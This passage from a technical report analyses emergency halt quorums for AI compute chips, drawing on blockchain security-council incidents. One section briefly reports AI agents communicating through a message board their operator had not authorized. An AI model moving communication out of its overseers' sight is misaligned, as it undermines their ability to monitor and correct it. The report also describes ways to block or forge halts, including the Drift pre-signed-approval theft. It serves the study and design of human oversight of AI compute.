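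The checklist in the emergency runbook by Patka and colleagues guards against this. Signers confirm that the order comes from the right signing group, goes to the right network and program, calls the expected pause function and contains no extra instructions. They then compare the order's fingerprint, a short number calculated from its contents, with the one shown on their hardware wallet. A signer who calculates the fingerprint on a separate computer will notice if the wallet has received a different order.

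Long fingerprints are tedious to compare at night. Chip keyholders could avoid most of this work because their devices would need to handle only one kind of message, so an HSM with its own screen could show "Stop site 14, order 27" in plain words. Bybit's devices had to handle almost any instruction, and a person can't easily tell what an unfamiliar instruction will do from a string of digits.

The rule on shared equipment also applies to review software. An attacker needs five devices to sign the same false order, because signatures on different orders can't be combined. If no more than four keyholders in a 5-of-7 quorum use the same review software, tampering with that software alone isn't enough to halt the chips.

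### Deciding in advance

Pre-agreed triggers are written conditions under which keyholders expect to sign. Without them, each keyholder has to work out what has happened and what would justify a halt. Capozzalo and Russo (2026), in *Arbitrum Froze $70M of Stolen Funds. Was it Wrong?*, argue that a security council's triggers should be public, objective and fixed beforehand. As a model, they suggest freezing money that published tracing standards link to a sanctioned group, and automatically reversing the freeze if the community does not ratify it in time. They compare this with stock exchange circuit breakers, which stop trading when prices fall too far.

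That rule would have shortened the Arbitrum council's ethical and political debates, but someone would still have had to write the transaction. A trigger therefore saves the most time when the order it leads to is also written in advance.

Triggers can also change what happens when keyholders are unsure. Goldfeder's default was to do nothing, so any unanswered question was a reason to wait. OpenAI's 30-minute procedure for suspicious activity defaults to a pause. A chip quorum could default to halting when the halt is narrow and short, and to doing nothing when the order would stop every chip.

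The runbook's triggers include an active exploit, a compromised key and "suspicious activity", which covers almost anything. A useful trigger for chips has to be more specific. For example, keyholders might sign if an AI system is communicating through a channel its operator did not authorize and the operator can't stop it within an hour. The first condition would have been met on 27 June 2026, when OpenAI's staff found the agents' message board but let the test run continue. This rule is written with hindsight, though, and would have been harder to think of in May.

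A group can shorten the other steps as well. If it lists the people who may request a halt, keyholders don't have to work out whether a requester has the right to ask. A fixed form can contain the draft order, the trigger it relies on, the evidence for it and the chips concerned. The table applies these measures to the fifth keyholder in the earlier example, and the shorter times are guesses.

| Stage | Unprepared (min) | Prepared (min) | What saves time |
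|---|---|---|---|
| Alert sent | 5 | 2 | A standard form with a draft order |
| Requester's identity confirmed | 5 | 3 | Named requesters and a known phone number |
| Evidence read | 25 | 10 | One page, arranged by trigger |
| Decision made | 20 | 10 | Agreed triggers and legal authority |
| Total for these stages | 55 | 25 | |

Saving 30 minutes would cut the time to signature from 110 minutes to 80, or from 85 to 55 for a keyholder who carries a signing device.

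### What drills can measure

Besides the paging tests and annual simulation, Patka and colleagues recommend testing communication channels every quarter. A full drill should check that every signer receives the alert, measure how long it takes to collect enough signatures, and lead to changes in the procedure. Signing groups publish testing schedules more readily than test results.

A few successful drills are weak evidence that a group will reliably meet its deadline. If it succeeds in 12 drills out of 12, it can claim with 95% confidence only that its success rate is above 78%. To claim a success rate above 95% with the same confidence, it would need 59 successes in a row, which would take 59 years of annual drills or about five years of monthly ones.

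Recording each person's response gives more information, since a monthly drill with seven keyholders produces 84 response times a year. The organisers can then use the binomial formula to estimate the group's success rate, although the estimate will be too high if keyholders tend to be unavailable together. They should hold some drills at night and at weekends.

Drills also leave out the hardest part of the decision, because signers usually suspect a drill and nobody loses money if they approve. A more realistic exercise would use ambiguous evidence and include requests that keyholders ought to refuse, such as an order that names the wrong site. A group that signs every practice order in 20 minutes might sign a false one just as quickly. The practice order should name a site that doesn't exist, so that it can't halt any real chips, and the signing device should display that name.

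### Staged triggers and hurried signers

Someone who knows a fixed trigger's conditions can try to create the appearance of an emergency, or keep a real one just short of the definition. Publishing general conditions while keeping the exact measurements private makes both harder. So does requiring evidence from two organisations that do not share systems. Keeping the measurements private is less transparent than Capozzalo and Russo would like, but the quorum could publish its evidence after the halt, as several people who replied to Arbitrum's notice demanded that its council do.

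A trigger can also be wrong because the people who wrote it did not foresee the emergency. A list drawn up before April probably would not have mentioned stolen ether that sat unmoved for two days, or a transaction that impersonated its holder. If keyholders could act only on listed triggers, they would have to ignore such a case. If a trigger obliged them to sign, they might stop a hospital's computers over a technicality.

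A reasonable compromise is to let keyholders sign quickly when a listed trigger is met, without requiring them to. Keyholders who refuse would state a reason, and requests that don't meet a listed trigger would get a full review. But the more freely keyholders can refuse, the less time the triggers save, because keyholders may reopen the debate each time.

Keyholders in a hurry may also sign without checking, which risks making the quorum a formality. Suppose each keyholder who examines a false request has a 10% chance of believing it, independently of the others. The table shows how often a false request would collect five of seven signatures if some keyholders sign without checking.

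| Keyholders who sign without checking | False request succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.018% |
| 1 | 0.13% |
| 2 | 0.86% |
| 3 | 5.2% |
| 4 | 27% |
| 5 | 100% |

A single careful keyholder would be fooled 10% of the time. A quorum with four careless members is easier to fool, because a false request needs to convince only one of the three people who look at it. Keyholders who all trust the same analyst are no harder to fool than that analyst, however carefully they read the report.

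Skipping the checks also saves less time than it appears to. Keyholders work in parallel, so if seven people each spend ten minutes on the evidence, they delay the order by about ten minutes in total. Keyholders are tempted to skip the checks mostly because they see that others have already signed. The running count in the runbook by Patka and colleagues shows who is missing, but it also puts pressure on those who haven't finished reading. The coordinator could keep the count private and contact the missing signers directly.

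## Fallback quorums when keyholders cannot be reached

Agreed triggers and careful checks don't help if the request never reaches the keyholders. An emergency may take down the networks they rely on, and an adversary who gains from delay has a reason to attack those networks. The KelpDAO thieves did something similar when they flooded servers with traffic, which left the verifier relying on servers they had tampered with. Cutting off any three keyholders is enough to block a 5-of-7 halt order.

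Organisers can give each keyholder more ways to receive a request. They can also set up a fallback quorum, which is a second group or a looser rule that applies when the main quorum can't act in time. Every fallback gives honest keyholders another way to halt the chips, but people who steal keys can use it too.

### Channels that fail together

Patka and colleagues advise sending an alert on the main channel and the backup platforms at the same time. Extra channels help only if they fail separately. If three channels each reach a keyholder 90% of the time and their failures are unrelated, at least one reaches the keyholder 99.9% of the time. If all three use the same mobile network and its outages cause every failure, the figure stays at 90%.

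| Channel | What it still depends on |
|---|---|
| Messaging app | Internet access and the app company's servers |
| Mobile call or text | Nearby masts, their power supply and the national operator |
| Landline to a staffed desk | The telephone exchange, the building's power and often its internet connection |
| Paging app | The paging company and the mobile network |
| Satellite phone | The satellite operator, a charged handset and a view of the sky |
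| Messenger in person | Open roads and enough time to travel |

One mobile operator's failure could disable the messaging app, the phone and the paging app together. A satellite phone doesn't depend on that operator, but it rings only if it is switched on and has a view of the sky. Keyholders could agree to switch theirs on and report in whenever ordinary service fails.

An approval needs little bandwidth. An ordinary signature is 64 bytes, or 128 hexadecimal digits, which a keyholder could read aloud over a bad line in about two minutes. The evidence for a halt needs far more bandwidth, so during an outage a keyholder might have to decide from a spoken summary and a code word.

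Keyholders can also be reachable but unable to sign. If the usual signing website is down, Patka and colleagues direct signers to a separate program with its own connection to the blockchain. Recon recommends that each signer own four hardware wallets, two for signing and two as backups.

A fallback quorum doesn't help if communication fails between the signers and the chips, because the halt order can't get through. Only chips on expiring licences will then stop.

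### Alternates

Organisers can add keyholders without raising the number of signatures required. Adding three alternates changes a 5-of-7 quorum to 5-of-10. If each keyholder independently has an 80% chance of signing within two hours, the chance of reaching the quorum in that time rises from 85.2% to 99.4%. Blocking a halt then takes six keyholders instead of three.

Increasing the number of keyholders from seven to ten raises the number of groups of five that can halt the chips from 21 to 252. At a 2% yearly risk of theft per key, the chance that a thief gets five keys rises from about 1 in 15 million to 1 in 1.4 million, which is still tiny. Ten keyholders can also split into two separate groups of five, so one group could halt the chips while the other restarted them. With seven keyholders, any two groups of five share at least three members. Requiring six signatures for a restart would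 prevent contradictory orders among ten keyholders, since a group of five and a group of six must overlap.

The alternates could instead serve as deputies to particular keyholders. If each of the seven has a deputy who can sign in their place, and both are 80% reliable, the chance that one of the two signs is 96%, and the quorum succeeds 99.8% of the time. The limits on keys per country still hold if each deputy comes from the same country as their keyholder. But this arrangement requires 14 people and gives a thief two targets for every seat.

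Under either arrangement, a chip can't check whether an alternate signed because the principal was unreachable or because the two disagreed. For security purposes, an alternate is therefore a full keyholder from the first day, and organisers have to vet alternates as carefully as principals.

ZKsync, another rollup on Ethereum, recently moved in the opposite direction. The ZKsync Security Council (2026) proposed cutting its membership from 12 to eight, partly because the project needed fewer upgrades and partly because banks preferred institutions to individuals. It scaled its other thresholds down in proportion, but kept the threshold for a short freeze at three so that a minimum number of members would always have to take part. If each member has an 80% chance of signing in time, at least three of the eight will do so 99.9% of the time. With fewer keys to target, the yearly chance of a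 thief getting three of them falls from 0.15% to 0.04%.

Alternates work against sleep, illness and travel. They do little when one outage silences everybody.

### A short halt by fewer keyholders

A smaller quorum can be allowed to halt chips for a fixed period, after which the chips restart unless the full quorum has confirmed the halt. Under ZKsync's *Schedule 3*, three of the eight council members can freeze the network for 12 hours, and six can freeze it for seven days. Ending a freeze early also takes six members.

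The members' service commitment is six hours, presumably to respond, so the short freeze is long enough for two such periods. If chip keyholders take 75 minutes to respond on average, the exponential model gives a 99.9% chance that five of seven will sign within about four hours and 20 minutes. A 12-hour halt would then give the full quorum ample time, unless the outage lasted longer than the halt.

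Lido, a service that pools ether to help run Ethereum, has used several versions of the same idea. An earlier version, GateSeal, let three of six committee members pause withdrawals for 11 days, according to Lido's *Emergency Brakes*. Lido set the length at twice the time its community needs to react, plus one day, which implies a reaction time of five days. If nobody acts, the pause ends by itself. The forum post *Renew GateSeal for the Withdrawal Queue and Validator Exit Bus Oracle* justified the tool on the grounds that a false alarm would stop only withdrawals, and only for a limited time.

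According to *Lido V2 GateSeal Committee*, a second quorum of five of the same six people can make the pause indefinite. *LIP-28*, a Lido governance proposal, explains that this quorum is higher because the effect lasts longer and the decision is not urgent. If each person again has an 80% chance of signing within two hours, the chance that at least three of the six sign in that time is 98.3%, and the chance that at least five do is only 65.5%, but the five have days to sign.

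These rules need a clock, but Petrie's security blocks count operations, and a halted chip performs none, so it could not time its own 12-hour halt. A signing service could time the halt by refusing to issue licences for 12 hours and then resuming. This works only if the licences are much shorter than the halt. With hourly licences, all busy chips would stop within an hour, but with 24-hour licences, half of them would still be running when the service resumed.

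A time limit on a halt is meaningless if the same three keyholders can order a new halt whenever the old one ends. L2BEAT's *Stages edge cases* treats a rollup pause as permanent if it expires but has no waiting period before the next one. Even limited pauses can add up. L2BEAT notes that Optimism has one three-month pause for a single chain and another for all chains, so someone could use them back to back to pause for six months.

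In an audit of ZKsync, OpenZeppelin (2024) noted that the council could repeat a 12-hour freeze after three days, so someone with enough stolen keys could have kept the network frozen for up to a sixth of the time. Under the current rules, once the council has used each of its two kinds of freeze, it can't freeze the network again until an emergency upgrade passes. That upgrade needs approval from six council members, five members of a separate guardian group and three signers from the ZKsync Foundation.

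A single-use power can be used up too early. The research firm Four Pillars compares GateSeal to a household fuse, because if the committee paused two of eight programs, it could not pause the other six later. An attacker could also provoke a harmless false alarm, wait for the keyholders to use their halt, and then begin the real attack. Lido's *CircuitBreaker*, the successor to GateSeal, reduces this risk by counting uses separately for each program. The committee can pause each program once, for 21 days at first, and needs a community vote to regain the power over that program. A chip scheme could likewise allow one short halt per data centre, so that a mistake at one site would not use up the power at the others.

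CircuitBreaker also requires the committee to send a "heartbeat", a practice transaction, at least once a year. A committee that misses this deadline loses the right to pause until the community restores it. This stops old, forgotten keys from remaining dangerous, but a committee that lost its keys the day after a heartbeat would appear able to act for almost a year. Chip keyholders could send a monthly heartbeat as part of their drills.

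### A threshold that falls with time

Another rule starts with a high threshold and lowers it if too few keyholders respond. The Liquid Network, a blockchain linked to Bitcoin, works this way. Its operators hold customers' bitcoin under an 11-of-15 rule, but two of three emergency keys can move the money if the network stays inactive for long enough. The intended wait was 14 days. Back (2020) explains in *Patching the Liquid Timelock Issue* that Blockstream, the company behind Liquid, holds all three emergency keys in offline storage around the world.

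In June 2020 the delay expired although there was no emergency. The operators' HSMs and servers used inconsistent settings, so the network sometimes renewed the delay just after it had expired. For 40 minutes, by Back's account, one company could have used two of the emergency keys to move 870 bitcoin, worth about $8 million. Moving them was supposed to require 11 operators. An outside developer estimated that the exposure lasted about an hour, according to CoinDesk's *Blockstream's Liquid Network Sent $8M in BTC Unsafely, Says Bitcoin Developer*. Nobody used the keys.

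Blockstream already knew about the bug, but updating the hardware security modules required hands-on access, which pandemic lockdowns made almost impossible. The temporary fix cut the intended wait from 14 days to seven. Chip keyholders who rely on a timed fallback would have the same trouble fixing a bug if the timer were in hardware that nobody could reach.

Optimism's *Liveness Module* (2026) uses a challenge instead of a simple timer. Each signing group chooses a fallback owner, usually another group with stronger security. The fallback owner can challenge the signing group to prove that it still has a quorum, and takes sole control if the group doesn't respond within a set period. Only the fallback owner can issue challenges, so strangers can't send a stream of them.

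Optimism adopted this rule in place of its earlier program for removing inactive members, which Lewellen had presented as a model. Malicious members could pass the earlier program's regular checks while refusing to sign anything else. Under the new rule, honest members can let the fallback take over by refusing to answer a challenge. This works only if the threshold is more than half the group, because otherwise the malicious members could answer the challenge by themselves.

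The challenge is useful for chips because it separates keyholders who can't be reached from those who have decided against a halt. With a plain timer, three keyholders could halt the chips an hour after the group had looked at the evidence and refused. Answering a challenge should take fewer than five signatures, because if four of seven keyholders oppose a halt and the other three are compromised, the four couldn't produce five.

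These arrangements probably don't suit a two-hour deadline. *Liquid Network* (Sawinyh, 2026) reports that Liquid's emergency keys now have a 28-day wait. A chip scheme would have to lower its threshold after about an hour. Suppose the threshold falls from five of seven to three of seven after an hour, and keyholders take 75 minutes on average to sign. Five would have signed within the hour in 32% of emergencies. In another 53%, three or four would have signed, and their order would become valid as soon as the hour was up. The lower threshold would decide more cases than the higher one. An attacker who wanted an unauthorized halt would then need three stolen keys and a way to keep the other keyholders offline for an hour.

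Something also has to establish that the hour has passed. Petrie's blocks can't do this, and a signing service would need a trustworthy record of when the request went out, or an attacker could backdate the request. Optimism's *Safer Safes*, the specification for the challenge, relies on the timestamps in Ethereum's blocks and assumes that Ethereum accepts transactions promptly. Optimism's *Deputy Pause Module*, which lets a delegate pause withdrawals, gives an hour as an example of a reasonable time for that. An hour would use up half of the two hours.

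The specification's cancellation rule would be worth borrowing. When a group has scheduled a transaction with a delay, a single member can cancel it. Each cancellation adds one to the number of members needed for the next, up to a cap, which is three for a 5-of-7 group. A successful transaction resets the number to one. Applied to a falling threshold, this rule would let one alert keyholder stop a thief's first attempt, but a single obstructive keyholder could not block a genuine halt more than once.

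### Orders signed in advance

Keyholders could also sign halt orders in advance and leave them with a custodian, who would only have to send one in an emergency. Cantina, a security company that sells incident response to blockchain projects, recommends keeping signed pause transactions ready and describes a pause within a minute of the first signal. Its staff would match the event to an agreed trigger in the first 45 seconds and phone a designated decision-maker, and the system would then submit the transaction. Cantina gives no measurements to support this timing. In its example, one person makes the final decision, although several people signed the transaction.

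A custodian who can release a complete order can halt the chips alone, and so can anyone who steals the order. To avoid this, organisers could collect only some of the signatures beforehand. The table shows the effect for a 5-of-7 quorum in which the chip counts individual signatures, assuming that each remaining keyholder has an 80% chance of signing within two hours, a mean response time of 75 minutes and a 2% yearly risk of theft.

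| Signed in advance | Still needed | Signed within two hours | Average wait | Chance that a thief with the stored signatures can get the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 7 | 85.2% | 82 min | Below 0.00001% |
| 2 | 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 59 min | 0.008% |
| 3 | 2 of 4 | 97.3% | 44 min | 0.23% |
| 4 | 1 of 3 | 99.2% | 25 min | 5.9% |
| 5 | None | Depends on the custodian | Release time only | 100% |

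Collecting two or three signatures in advance would speed up the halt considerably without letting the custodian act alone. But the keyholders who signed early would have approved a halt without knowing the reason for it. They would also have to specify which chips to halt, either with one order for each data centre or with a single order covering everything. If an emergency arose at a site the orders didn't cover, the stored signatures would be useless.

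The attackers in the Drift theft of April 2026 used approvals they had collected beforehand. They began courting Drift's contributors in about autumn 2025, according to The Hacker News (2026), and eventually got signatures from two members of its security council. The council required only two of its five members to approve an action, and it had no delay between approval and execution.

Drift runs on the Solana blockchain, where an ordinary transaction expires about 90 seconds after signing, according to Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit*. The attackers got around this limit with a "durable nonce", a stored number that keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely. Drift's first public statement, quoted in Garcia's (2026) *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million from Solana*, named durable nonces.

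BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) traces the preparation through blockchain records:

- On 23 March, four durable nonce accounts appeared. Two were linked to council members and two belonged to the attackers.
- On 27 March, Drift replaced a council member, which voided the approvals collected so far.
- By 30 March, the attackers had approvals under the new membership. BlockSec suggests that signers expect administrative requests during such a change, which made them easier to deceive.
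- At about 16:05 UTC on 1 April, a minute after Drift had made a legitimate test withdrawal, the attackers submitted two signed transactions in quick succession and took control.

The approvals were at least two days old when the attackers used them. By then the signers could not simply withdraw them, because only whoever controlled the stored number could have cancelled the transactions, by changing it.

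Pre-signed chip orders would be even harder to cancel. Drift's old approvals stopped working when its membership changed, but a chip with a hardwired public key would keep accepting an order signed years earlier, even after the keyholders had refreshed their shares, unless the chip had since stored a higher serial number. Optimism's specification for its signing groups warns that when a fallback owner takes over a group and removes its protections, transactions the group had cancelled may become valid again. The fallback owner has to invalidate the old signatures as part of the recovery.

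BlockSec recommends a delay before any high-privilege action takes effect, so that someone can notice and stop a malicious one. For a halt order, that delay would cancel out the time saved by signing in advance. Recon's advice to let only members of the signing group submit a fully approved transaction is more suitable, because stolen signatures would not be enough. A chip could similarly require a fresh signature from a separate release key. If a thief had a 2% chance each year of obtaining the stored order and an independent 2% chance of obtaining the release key, the chance of obtaining both in the same year would be 0.04%.

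### Whether the weakest path decides

The main objection to fallbacks is that a thief will choose the easiest way to halt the chips. If five of seven keyholders can order a halt, or three can under a fallback rule, a thief needs only three keys, and the higher threshold offers no protection against an unauthorized halt. The table applies the earlier assumptions to each arrangement and also assumes a 2% risk for an escrowed order.

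| Arrangement | Signed within two hours | What a thief needs | Yearly chance | What the chip or signing service has to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-of-7 alone | 85.2% | 5 of 7 keys | Below 0.00001% | Nothing more |
| 5-of-10 with alternates | 99.4% | 5 of 10 keys | 0.00007% | Nothing more |
| 3-of-7 for 12 hours | 99.5% | 3 of 7 keys | 0.026% | When 12 hours have passed |
| 5-of-7 falling to 3-of-7 after an hour | 99.5% | 3 of 7 keys and an hour without objection | Up to 0.026% | When a genuine request went out |
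| Complete order in escrow | Depends on the custodian | The order | 2% | Nothing more |

The objection is right about the odds but leaves out how much harm each kind of halt can do. At $2 per chip-hour, stopping a million chips for 12 hours wastes $24 million of computing. A 0.026% yearly chance of that costs about $6,200 a year on average. In return, the chance of a timely halt rises by about 14 percentage points. If there is a 10% chance each year of an emergency that would do $300 million of harm, that increase is worth about $4.3 million a year.

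The fallback is still worthwhile if keyholders share equipment. A 1% yearly chance of a flaw in an HSM that three keyholders share would raise the expected cost to about $240,000, far less than the benefit. This depends on the halt having a short time limit. A 21-day halt like Lido's would waste about $1 billion, so the expected cost of a 1% yearly chance of such a flaw would exceed the fallback's benefit. A pause that long is acceptable for Lido because it mostly just delays users' access to their money.

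A time limit therefore answers the objection if the halt ends without anyone's signature, the smaller quorum cannot repeat it at will, and most of the harm builds up over time, as losses from idle computing do. A thief who stops a hospital's systems for 12 hours, or a defender's AI tools in the middle of a cyberattack, does the damage long before the limit expires. Barring the smaller quorum from halting chips used for such work would help more than shortening the halt.

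Orders issued under the other fallbacks would also have to be temporary. Otherwise, three signatures under a falling threshold, or a stolen order, could stop the chips indefinitely. If both produced only a 12-hour halt, the falling threshold's only advantage over letting three keyholders order that halt immediately would be the hour in which others could object.

Recent thefts also show that the ordinary signing path can be weaker than the fallback. The attackers in the Drift case went through the council's ordinary threshold. Liquid lost about 4,000 bitcoin, worth about $320 million, on 6 September 2026, and its emergency keys were not used. At least 11 of its 15 operators' HSMs had signed the withdrawal because a software bug had created coins that looked genuine. They then signed two more batches of withdrawals, the last more than two hours later, with about 95% of the reserve already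 gone. A short halt by a few members would have suited that situation, although the first withdrawal caused nearly all the loss.

The hardest case for a time limit is an outage that lasts longer than the halt. If three keyholders stop the chips for 12 hours and nobody can reach the other four in that time, the chips restart while the emergency continues. Letting the same three extend the halt once would add 12 hours, but it would also raise the maximum a thief could waste to $48 million. Letting them extend it without limit would give them permanent control.
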